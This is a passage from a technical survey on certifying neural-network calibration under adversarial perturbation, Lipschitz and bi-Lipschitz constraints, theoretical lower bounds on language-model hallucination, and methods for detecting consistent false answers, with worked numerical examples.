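Once someone has measured a network's calibration on labelled examples, a sensitivity bound can limit how much an attacker can worsen it. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, show that certifying only the label does not protect calibration. They made small changes to pictures that altered the network's confidence but not its label. On ImageNet, changing each colour value by at most two levels raised the calibration error of a standard network, ResNet-50, from 3.7% to 47.2%. Its accuracy stayed the same, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack. Training the network to resist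 attacks on its labels reduced the damage, but an attack could still raise the error from 9.0% to 13.5%.

A sensitivity bound lets us calculate a range for the confidence. For the network with L = 1 and scores of 2 and 0, if the picture changes by a distance of at most 0.5, the margin changes by at most √2 · 1 · 0.5, or about 0.71. The margin therefore stays between 1.29 and 2.71, and the confidence stays between 78% and 94%.

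Emde and colleagues get their ranges from randomized smoothing. Its limit of 1/σ on vote probabilities converted by Φ⁻¹ also applies to the average confidence over the noisy copies, converted the same way. With σ = 0.5 and R = 0.25, a confidence of 90% therefore stays between 78% and 96%, apart from sampling error.

They use these ranges to bound the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. If the labels can't change within the radius, the worst case is that every right answer has the lowest confidence in its range and every wrong answer has the highest.

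Suppose a classifier makes two predictions at 85% confidence, one right and one wrong, and each confidence can move between 75% and 95%. The Brier score is (0.15² + 0.85²)/2, or 0.37. In the worst case, confidence in the right prediction falls to 75% and confidence in the wrong one rises to 95%, which raises the score to (0.25² + 0.95²)/2, or 0.48.

Expected calibration error is harder to bound because it depends on how the predictions are grouped. Suppose we group them into ten-point ranges of confidence. Both predictions start in the 80–90% group, where the average confidence is 85% and the accuracy is 50%, so the error is 35 points. If confidence in the right answer falls to 75% and confidence in the wrong one rises to 95%, they are in separate groups with gaps of 25 and 95 points, and the error becomes 60 points. The calibration error has risen by 25 points, although neither confidence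 has changed by more than 10.

Finding the worst case for many predictions requires choosing a group and a confidence for each one. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem where some variables must be whole numbers, and solve it only approximately. If the solver misses the worst case, its result is too low, just as power iteration underestimates the spectral norm if it stops early. Their bound on the Brier score is proven if the ranges are valid, but they call their calibration error figure an approximate certificate.

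Even these approximate figures rise quickly with the radius. On CIFAR-10, the lowest worst-case calibration error for networks trained in the usual way to resist attacks was 10.9% at a radius of 0.05, 27.8% at 0.2, 49.3% at 0.5 and 56.4% at 1. Emde and colleagues then trained the networks on attacks aimed at calibration, which lowered the error to 41.3% at 0.5 and 47.1% at 1 but made little difference at the smaller radii. At a radius of 0.5, a change spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture moves each colour value by only 2.3 levels.

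These calculations use the correct label of every picture and cover only predictions whose label is certified at the chosen radius. The sensitivity bound then shows how much the measured calibration could deteriorate. Similarly, *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) bounds how much an attack can weaken conformal prediction, which reports a set of labels with a statistical guarantee of including the right one.

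### CalCErt and its three terms

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, proposed a simpler certificate for medical image classifiers. It needs no special training and no noisy copies. It groups predictions by confidence and bounds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, for any change to the pictures of size R or less:

gap under attack ≤ measured gap + sampling allowance + S · R.

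The measured gap comes from unaltered, labelled pictures. The sampling allowance is √(ln(2/α)/(2n)), where n is the number of pictures in the group and α is the permitted chance of error, set to 0.05. S is the steepest slope of the confidence found at any picture in the group. The bound covers only pictures whose confidence is far enough inside the group's range that, based on S, the attack can't move them out of the group.

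Suppose a group has 100 pictures, a measured gap of 3 percentage points and S = 1. With R = 0.1, the radius used in the experiments, the bound is 3 + 13.6 + 10, or 26.6 percentage points.

The formula correctly splits the gap under attack into three parts, but two of those parts can be larger than the terms meant to bound them.

The term S · R uses the slope at the original picture as if it applied throughout the ball around it. Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, and it can fail badly when a classifier is very confident. For example, suppose a two-label classifier of a single number x has a margin of 60x. At x = 0.1, the margin is 6 and the confidence is 99.8%. Softmax is almost flat there, so the slope of the confidence is only 0.15. For R = 0.1, the formula therefore allows the confidence to fall by 1.5 percentage points. But moving x from 0.1 to 0 reduces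 the margin to 0 and the confidence to 50%.

A valid bound would have to use the steepest slope anywhere in the ball. In this example, the slope reaches 15 at x = 0, so the term would be 150 percentage points, which is too large to guarantee anything.

The sampling allowance is meant to cover the difference between accuracy before and after the attack. Its formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the population average, but an attacker doesn't sample at random. If a group has 1,000 pictures, all classified correctly, and an attack changes the label on half of them, accuracy falls by 50 percentage points, but the allowance is only 4.3 points.

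We could repair both terms if we knew the network's Lipschitz constant L. If every picture in a group has a certified radius of at least R, no label in the group can change, so accuracy on those pictures stays the same. The sampling allowance then only has to cover the difference between these pictures and new ones from the same source. Because softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, the confidence can change by at most L · R/2.

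For L = 1 and R = 0.1, the confidence can change by at most 5 percentage points. For the LiST network, with L = 34.66 and the same R, the limit is 173 points, which is no help because confidence can never change by more than 100, so we have to use the margin instead. The margin can change by at most 4.9, so a CIFAR-10 picture with a margin of 10 keeps a margin of at least 5.1 and a confidence of at least 94%.

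Fillioux and colleagues tested CalCErt on 11 medical data sets, including pictures of blood cells and retinas, with one kind of random noise and four kinds of attack. They measured coverage, the share of groups in which the gap stayed within the bound. For vision transformers, coverage was between 0.90 and 0.99 on eight data sets whose test pictures resembled the labelled ones. Coverage was below 0.5 when they instead used the calibration error measured on noisy or attacked pictures as the bound.

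This coverage is useful evidence, but it comes from tests and is not a proof. With α = 0.05, a valid bound should hold in at least 95% of groups on average, against any attack. For the smaller vision transformers, it held in only 90% or 91% of groups under three of the four attacks. Coverage is also easier to achieve with a loose bound, and for these networks the bound was on average 32 to 50 percentage points from the actual gap.

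Coverage was lower on three data sets of organ images whose test pictures differed from the labelled ones. For vision transformers, it was often at least 0.6 and never above 0.93. For ResNet-18, an older kind of network, it was at least 0.95 on the familiar data sets but only 0.23 to 0.57 on the unfamiliar ones. The gap is measured on labelled pictures, and it can be different for another kind of picture even when nobody attacks the model.

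### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Temperature scaling has the same weakness. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) reported that correcting confidence after training works well on data like the labelled examples, but can fail when the inputs change even mildly. Ideally, a classifier would become less confident as its inputs became less familiar.

Ordinary classifiers don't reliably become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, because their confidence depends on distance from the boundary between labels, not from the training data. Suppose a classifier is trained on cats at x = −1 and dogs at x = 1, and its scores for dog and cat are x/√2 and −x/√2. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. At x = 1, it labels the input a dog with 80% confidence. At x = 10, far from the training data, it gives the same label with 99.9999% confidence.

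*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues that good confidence estimates require distance awareness, meaning that uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. If the right labels for unfamiliar inputs could be anything, the strategy with the best worst-case result is to use the trained network on familiar inputs and give every label the same probability on unfamiliar ones.

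The Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) replaces the last layer of the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. But the Gaussian process receives features, the numbers calculated by the earlier layers, rather than the original input. If those layers give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, a problem called feature collapse, the Gaussian process assigns both inputs the same uncertainty.

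An upper bound on sensitivity can't prevent feature collapse. Suppose each animal has two measurements, ear length and tail length, and a layer keeps only the ear length. The layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, since dropping a measurement never increases a distance. But a mouse and a cat with equally long ears get the same features, however different their tails are. Collapse is complete when a layer gives every input the same features, and such a layer has a Lipschitz constant of zero, the smallest possible.

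The features must therefore also change by at least some minimum amount when the input changes. If h is the part of the network that calculates the features, Liu and colleagues require

L₁ · ‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖h(u) − h(v)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖u − v‖,

with L₁ greater than zero. A function that satisfies both inequalities is bi-Lipschitz. The upper bound prevents trivial changes to an input from making it seem unfamiliar, and the lower bound keeps different inputs apart.

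In a residual network, an upper bound on the sensitivity of part of each layer gives a lower bound on the sensitivity of the whole layer. Each layer, or block, adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g has a Lipschitz constant α below 1, the corrections for two inputs at distance d differ by at most α·d, so the block's outputs are at least (1 − α)·d apart. SNGP limits α by controlling the spectral norms of the weight matrices, but the guarantee weakens with depth. With α = 0.5 and 12 blocks, the lower bound L₁ is 0.5¹², or about 0.0002, and the upper bound L₂ is 1.5¹², or about 130.

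Liu and colleagues tested the two parts of SNGP separately. The table gives calibration errors on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur and similar damage, on CIFAR-100, and on a language task. In the language task, the model BERT had to identify which service a user wanted, and some requests matched none of the available services.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, damaged | CIFAR-100 | User requests |
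|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% | 2.4% |
| Spectral norms limited | 2.5% | 17.8% | 9.8% | 3.7% |
| Gaussian process only | 2.9% | 17.5% | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Both (SNGP) | 1.8% | 9.0% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

Limiting the spectral norms alone did not improve calibration on any of these tests, and the average calibration error was slightly higher each time. It did help the model detect unfamiliar pictures. The score for telling photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 0.78 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect, and SNGP reached 0.99.

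### Later doubts about the lower bound

A year later, Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that the usual explanation for these results was flawed. Image networks typically calculate fewer features than the picture has colour values, and Smith and colleagues proved that a function that reduces the number of dimensions can't be bi-Lipschitz. The simplest case is a matrix with more columns than rows. It must send some direction to zero, so two inputs that differ only in that direction get identical features.

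Their theorem covers every possible input, so a network might still keep ordinary photographs apart. That is less reassuring when the purpose is to recognise unusual inputs. Most researchers had also allowed α to exceed 1 because this worked better in practice, but the formula then gives no lower bound.

Smith and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why the method still works. Shrinking a picture removes fine detail but preserves its broad pattern of light and dark. If two pictures differ mainly in that pattern, and their features do too throughout the network, limiting the spectral norms keeps those features apart. Smith and colleagues could not prove that this condition holds in the later layers.

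The training constraint may not be necessary. In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) measured how much the features of pictures in the same class varied at each layer. Limiting the spectral norms delayed the collapse of this variation until the final layer. But an ordinary network also had earlier layers whose features had not yet collapsed and already separated the classes well. Jimenez and Katzfuss attached a new statistical model to one of those layers, which helped an older network, VGG-16, trained on digits, to detect pictures of clothing as unfamiliar. A random digit got a higher familiarity score than a random piece of clothing 93% of the time with the original features, and almost always with the earlier ones.

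Researchers still disagree about whether collapse, the tight packing of each class's features, is harmful. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) found that collapse generally makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect but makes the features less useful for new tasks. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls features towards the centre of their class, makes detection worse. Tight classes leave more empty space for unfamiliar inputs, but this helps only if the network places those inputs there.

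Detecting unfamiliar inputs also doesn't ensure calibration on them. A detector can separate house numbers from animals without any information about how often the classifier is right. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) tested SNGP and similar methods on gradually worsening images, including simulated driving scenes. The methods detected unfamiliar data well but were poorly calibrated as conditions changed. For some of them, the strength of the constraint on the features was only weakly related to detection or calibration.

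Researchers are still working on how to keep models, including language models, calibrated when conditions change. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) trained Llama3-8B on one set of exam questions and tested its calibration on three others. On corrupted CIFAR images, the paper's method gave lower calibration errors than most alternatives.

On familiar pictures, Jimenez and Katzfuss found almost no benefit from limiting the spectral norms. A large CIFAR-10 network had a calibration error of 2.3% without the limit and 2.2% with it, and 96.0% accuracy either way. Fitting a new statistical model to an earlier layer of the unconstrained network, using labelled pictures, reduced the calibration error to 0.5%.

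## Would a less sensitive model have to hallucinate less?

A language model is calibrated, in one sense, if it produces each kind of statement about as often as real text does. Several theorems show that such a model must write falsehoods at some minimum rate. If limiting sensitivity lowered that minimum, we would have a reason to expect less sensitive models to hallucinate less.

### Facts that appear only once

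Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied facts that can't be worked out from other such facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. They assumed ideal conditions, in which the training text contains no errors, the world doesn't change, and each document states at most one such fact. In their setup, the model writes documents without a prompt.

The bound depends on how often a new document would state a fact that the training text lacks. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates that frequency from the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose 200 of 1,000 training documents each state a fact found in no other document. If we remove one document at random, there is a 20% chance that its fact appears in none of the other 999. So about 20% of new documents should also state a fact that the training text lacks.

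A calibrated model has to give unseen statements roughly the same total probability, 20%. It can't tell which of them are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, then with probability at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300·F/H − 7/√n.

If a model is trained on a million documents, 20% of facts appear only once in them, and each fact has a million plausible falsehoods of the same kind, then a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at a rate of at least 20% − 0.03% − 0.7%, or about 19.3%.

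No proof could raise this minimum much, because *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) also describes a nearly calibrated model that, in this example, would repeat training facts 80% of the time and make random claims that are not in its training data the other 20%. The argument gives no reason to expect hallucinations about facts that many documents repeat, such as the titles of published books, or about facts that follow from rules, such as sums.

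### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They did this by showing that a model that generates only valid statements could also classify statements as valid or invalid.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The test for the judge is a mixture, half of it valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text and half errors drawn uniformly from E. The judge accepts a statement if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Without prompts, the inequality is

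generation error ≥ 2 · judging error − |V|/|E| − δ.

Generation error is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and judging error is the share of the mixture that the model misjudges. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training source that those statements make up.

The judge can go wrong in two ways. The first is to accept an error. Each error has probability 1/(2|E|) in the mixture, but the model generates any error the judge accepts with probability above 1/|E|. Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's generation error rate as to the judge's error rate.

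The judge can also reject valid statements. Suppose the valid statements it rejects make up 20% of the training source, and therefore 10% of the mixture. If δ = 0, the model must assign 20% of its output probability to statements the judge rejects. It assigns each rejected valid statement a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the 20% goes to errors.

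For birthdays, suppose again that 20% of the training facts appear only once, so about 20% of new questions concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. The judge can only guess on these, so it misjudges about 10% of the mixture, and doubling this gives 20%. With 364 wrong dates per person and a billion training examples, the corrections in Kalai and colleagues' theorem for arbitrary facts subtract about one percentage point. A calibrated model therefore errs on at least 19% of birthday questions. Kalai and Vempala's earlier formula guarantees nothing here, because it subtracts 300·F/H, which is 82 percentage points.

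### Where could a limit on L enter?

Both results hold for any learning method, so they cover a network with L = 1 as well as one with L = 10²⁶⁴. A limit on L could still matter if it changed one of the quantities in the inequalities.

Lower sensitivity can't change the share of facts that appear only once in the training text, nor can it help a model judge facts it never saw. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues point out that when the training text contains no information about a person's birthday, we can imagine drawing that birthday at random after training. Whichever date the model favours, that date has a 1/365 chance of being right.

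The miscalibration term δ can depend on L. Suppose the statements a model accepts make up 80% of the training source but get only 70% of the model's probability, so δ = 0.1. Scaling their probabilities up slightly would lower the training loss, so training would normally remove the gap. A tight limit on L might prevent that adjustment, in which case the guaranteed minimum error would be ten percentage points lower than it would be without the gap.

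But a lower guaranteed minimum doesn't mean the model makes fewer errors. A model that answers "1 January" to every birthday question has L = 0. Its δ is nearly 1, so the inequality guarantees nothing, yet the model is wrong about 99.7% of people.

A limit on L can also cause errors. Kalai and colleagues show that if no model of a given type can judge validity well, every calibrated model of that type must generate errors. They give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model gives "her mind" the same probability in both, and its average error is one half.

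A sensitivity bound can have a similar effect, as it did for nearby pictures of a cat and a dog. Let a be the probability of "her mind" after "She" and b the probability of "her mind" after "He". The average error is ((1 − a) + b)/2, or (1 − (a − b))/2. If the prompts are a distance d apart and the sensitivity bound is L, a − b is at most L·d, so the error is at least (1 − L·d)/2. If L·d = 0.2, the model errs at least 40% of the time, even though the distinction is easy to learn.

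Lower sensitivity may still help where similar questions have related answers. As Bartlett and colleagues' bound suggested, it can make a model's success on training examples better evidence that it will succeed on new ones. This doesn't help with arbitrary facts, which a model can't infer from other examples.

### False claims as a way to save memory

So far, the falsehoods have come from facts that the model never saw. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) removes that cause. Its model has seen every true claim and may treat all others as false. The model gives each plausible claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. Its only limitation is memory, measured by how many bits of information about the facts its weights hold after training.

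When true claims are a tiny fraction of plausible ones, the memory needed per fact is provably a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here the distributions are the scores of true claims and the scores of false ones. Under logarithmic loss, which is common in training, there is only one best way to use a limited memory. The model gives every true claim the same high score, gives most false claims a score of zero, and gives the remaining fraction q of false claims the same high score as the true ones. This takes log₂(1/q) bits per fact.

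To see where the logarithm comes from, imagine a long numbered list of random sets of claims, each containing one claim in 1,024. We want a set that contains all n facts. A given set does so with probability (1/1,024)ⁿ, so we have to look through about 1,024ⁿ sets, and writing down the number of the right one takes about 10n bits. With ten bits per fact, we can accept every fact and reject all but one in 1,024 of the false claims. If there are a million false claims for every true one, nearly a thousand false claims per fact are still accepted.

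Raising the score needed for acceptance doesn't remove the falsely accepted claims, because they have the same scores as the facts. Guo and Li also prove that in a very large universe of claims, a yes-or-no rule can avoid all false acceptances only if it rejects every claim or has unlimited memory. Retrieval from an external database helps because the facts no longer have to fit in the weights.

The theorem describes an ideal limit, but small networks came close to it. Guo and Li trained transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Some false strings got scores as high as the true ones, and the divergence of one network's scores was only about 12% above the theoretical minimum for its error rates.

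A limit on L can't avoid this trade-off, because the theorem covers every way of storing the facts. It may well make the trade-off worse, because a false claim can differ from a true one by a single character. Guo and Li also fine-tuned a language model to recognise 10,000 random 13-digit numbers. Suppose a sensitivity bound lets the score change by at most 0.2 per changed digit. A model that gives a true number a score of 0.9 must then give at least 0.7 to all 117 numbers that differ from it in one digit, nearly all of them false. It can score those numbers below 0.7 only by also lowering the true number's score.

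### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, link sensitivity directly to memorisation. They consider a network with p parameters and n training examples, each consisting of d numbers and a label. The labels are noisy, meaning that the inputs don't fully determine them. If the network's training error is clearly below the noise level, it must have memorised some of the noise. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that with high probability such a network has

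L ≥ √(n·d/p).

For a million examples with 1,000 dimensions and a network with 100 million parameters, this gives √10, or about 3. Bringing L down to about 1 would take around a billion parameters, or 1,000 per example. If L didn't matter, a million parameters could be enough to fit the labels.

The result rests on three assumptions:

- The parameters have limited size, and a small change in them changes the network's outputs only a little.
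- The labels contain noise, and the network fits them more closely than the noise level.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere have this property, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.

The proof relies mainly on isoperimetry. For suitably scaled Gaussian inputs with 1,000 dimensions, a function with L = 1 differs from its average by more than 0.2 on at most about four inputs in a billion. Suppose each label is randomly +1 or −1. A function chosen in advance with a small L can't output both values often, so it matches all n labels with probability at most roughly exp(−n·d/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. For a reasonable chance that at least one of them fits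 all the labels, p must be at least n·d/L², which rearranges to the law.

The answer of 3 depends heavily on the assumption about the inputs. Under a weaker condition that allows more extreme values, Bubeck and Sellke's argument gives only n·√d/p, or about 0.3 in the example. Peter's *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the original rate under a similarly weak condition, but only if the number of parameters times a logarithmic factor is at most 61 times the number of examples. The network in the example has 100 parameters per example, so this result does not apply to it. According to Peter, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a bound of order √(n/p), or 0.1 here, for arbitrary inputs of bounded size.

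The right value of d is uncertain too. MNIST pictures have 784 pixels, but Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates that the pictures effectively vary in only slightly more than ten dimensions. It is also unclear whether questions put to a language model approximately satisfy isoperimetry.

The original theorem is about squared error, but similar results exist for classification. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) finds that classifiers need on the order of n·d parameters to combine low training error with stability. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension to the loss functions commonly used to train classifiers.

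An arbitrary fact resembles label noise because nothing in the question predicts the answer. If the law applied to such facts, a network with p parameters could memorise at most about p·L²/d of them. With 100 million parameters and 1,000 dimensions, the limit would be about a million facts when L is about 3 and 100,000 when L = 1. Lowering L without adding parameters could therefore make a model memorise fewer facts. In Guo and Li's terms, if the memory available fell from ten bits per fact to five, the share of false claims accepted would rise from one in 1,024 to one in 32.

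The law doesn't determine whether the model outputs a guess or "I don't know" when asked about a fact it failed to memorise. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training at the noise level avoids the need for a high L, and declining to answer questions about arbitrary facts would avoid it in much the same way. The law also covers only training examples, so it doesn't apply to facts absent from the training data.

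A bound on L also does not favour true labels over false ones. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function with n·(d + 1) parameters that fits any labels with an L of order 1, as long as the training inputs are far enough apart. It stores every input with its label and places a smooth bump around each input. The bump is as high as the label and falls to zero before it reaches the next input. If we read zero as "I don't know", this function gives every stored answer and abstains far from the training inputs. As with the swapped cat and dog scores, reversing every label leaves L unchanged.

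Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee low sensitivity either. Peter cites work on random features models, a simple type of network that stays sensitive however many parameters it has.

### Models that decline to answer

A model that always outputs "I don't know" has L = 0 and never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues' inequality allows this because the model is badly calibrated. Suppose the training source answers 90% of questions and gives "I don't know" for the rest. The judge built from this model rejects every true answer. True answers make up 45% of the mixture, so twice the judging error is 90%. The model outputs "I don't know" 100% of the time instead of 10%, so δ is also 90%, and the guaranteed minimum error is zero.

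Comparing four programs that answer birthday questions shows that this model's safety doesn't come from low sensitivity. We measure the distance between two questions by the number of letters changed.

| Program | Sensitivity | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "I don't know" | Zero | None |
| Always says "1 January" | Zero | 99.7% |
| Gives the date if the exact name is on a checked list, otherwise says "I don't know" | Highest possible | None |
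| Calculates an arbitrary date from the letters of the name | Highest possible | About 99.7% |

In the last two programs, changing one letter can move the probability of an answer from 0 to 1, the largest possible change. Low sensitivity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues use a program like the one with the checked list to argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been trained only to imitate text. Later training can reduce hallucinations while making the model less well calibrated.

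But a model that gives up calibration can still hallucinate. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that facts are rare and that unseen ones are impossible to pick out. They prove that any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training text almost certainly gives some to falsehoods. If there are at least a million unseen statements for every fact, then with probability 99%, at least 99.99% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. Only a model that never goes beyond its training text avoids hallucination completely, whatever its L. The assumptions leave out truths that a model could work out, such as 17 < 124,398, so the result is much too pessimistic for arithmetic.

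A model should answer when it is likely to be right and abstain otherwise, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this. The tests usually give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a better expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some target t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points, so an answer with probability c of being right has an expected score of c − 9(1 − c), which is positive only if c is above 0.9.

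To do well under these rules, a model has to distinguish answers it knows from guesses. A bound on L does not separate the two, but the measured stability of a particular answer might.

Even a model that abstains sensibly can't always answer as many questions as we would like. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, studies how many questions a program can be sure to answer correctly if it may abstain on the rest. No program that always replies can answer "yes" to every statement that standard axioms of arithmetic can prove and "no" to every statement they can disprove, even if it may abstain on all others. A program that may run forever can do this by searching for a proof either way, but it never replies if there isn't one. The obstacle comes from the range of questions, not the kind of program, so no choice of L removes it. For arithmetic with addition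 but no multiplication, a program can in principle answer every question correctly without abstaining.

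## Are false answers less stable than true ones?

False answers are less stable than true ones on average, because a language model often gives a different answer each time it guesses. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Disagreement between repeated answers is therefore a useful warning sign, but models give some false answers as consistently as true ones. Several researchers have tried to detect those false answers from instability inside the network instead.

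### Detection by disagreement

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a method for detecting confabulations, which are false and arbitrary answers. A model produces them, for example, when asked for a birthday it never saw in training. The method samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. A second model checks whether two answers imply each other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do, and those that do go in the same group.

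In the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, if a share pₖ of the answers falls in group k, then

semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ · ln pₖ.

The three different birthdays give an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10. If DeepSeek-V3 had answered 3 July all three times, the entropy would have been zero, but the answer would still have been wrong.

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen true one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

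Semantic entropy still works well on the errors it was built to detect, which vary between samples. On these errors, *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Semantic entropy does much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which models learn from people and repeat confidently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 on these questions, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal values whether an answer is right, usually after training on answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

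Models often hallucinate without any disagreement among their sampled answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that the share of hallucinations where all the sampled answers fell into one group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on a set of financial summaries. Semantic entropy is zero in all these cases. Token probabilities still helped somewhat, since the median uncertainty was higher for false answers than for true ones on six of seven data sets. Neither measure reliably detects false answers that a model gives consistently and confidently.

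### Errors that repeat

Tan and colleagues studied consistent errors. They took each model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more. They called the first answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then tested several detectors on two sets of questions, one about science and one about general trivia. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and both sets.

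| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The sharp drop in semantic entropy's performance follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. They kept only false answers with no disagreement, while some true answers varied. If a fifth of the true answers show some disagreement and none of the false ones do, the AUROC is 0.4, which is worse than chance. The drop for probes is more informative, because probes don't measure disagreement. It suggests that the network's internal representations of repeated errors are also more like those of true answers than other errors are.

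Larger models don't seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of these errors stayed about the same or rose slightly with size, while inconsistent errors became much rarer, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. These models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for the newest ones.

A second model helps because different models often repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Part of that difference may arise because the Llama model is five times larger and answers more questions correctly. When Qwen2.5-72B served as the second model for Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the chosen setting used only the larger model's internal values.

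Some false answers also persist even when the model is given evidence against them. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) reports this for false answers that a model gives with unusually high confidence, which it calls "delusions".

### Certain with one prompt, right with another

Confidence in an answer is different from stability across prompts. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly all six times, once with its most likely answer and five times with random sampling. They then added text before each question. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. In another, which contained a few spelling mistakes, two students were taking a hard test.

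The models now got some of the questions wrong, often with high certainty. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, how far that probability exceeded the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

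Training a model to follow instructions made its confidence less informative. About 20% of the wrong answers from the base version of Mistral-7B had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the instruction-tuned version had a probability of at least 0.9.

Of the questions that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong with high certainty after either introduction, 27% were ones it got wrong with high certainty after both. The overlap for randomly chosen errors was about 4%, so the high-certainty errors weren't just noise.

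The model answers correctly when someone asks the question plainly, so these errors depend on the added text. Repeatedly sampling the same prompt can't reveal this. A typical sensitivity bound wouldn't prevent these errors either, because the added text moves the input far from the plain question.

### Steady outputs, unsteady gradients

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, looked for a sign of error in stable answers. They define a stubborn hallucination as a false answer that stays the same under small random changes to the question's embeddings. Formally, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after the change must be below a small threshold. Well-known truths also meet this condition, so the output alone can't separate the two.

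They therefore examine the gradient, which shows how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The loss here is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to its own answer. They hypothesise that a fact learned from many contexts lies in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, while a memorised falsehood lies in a sharp minimum, where small changes raise the loss steeply.

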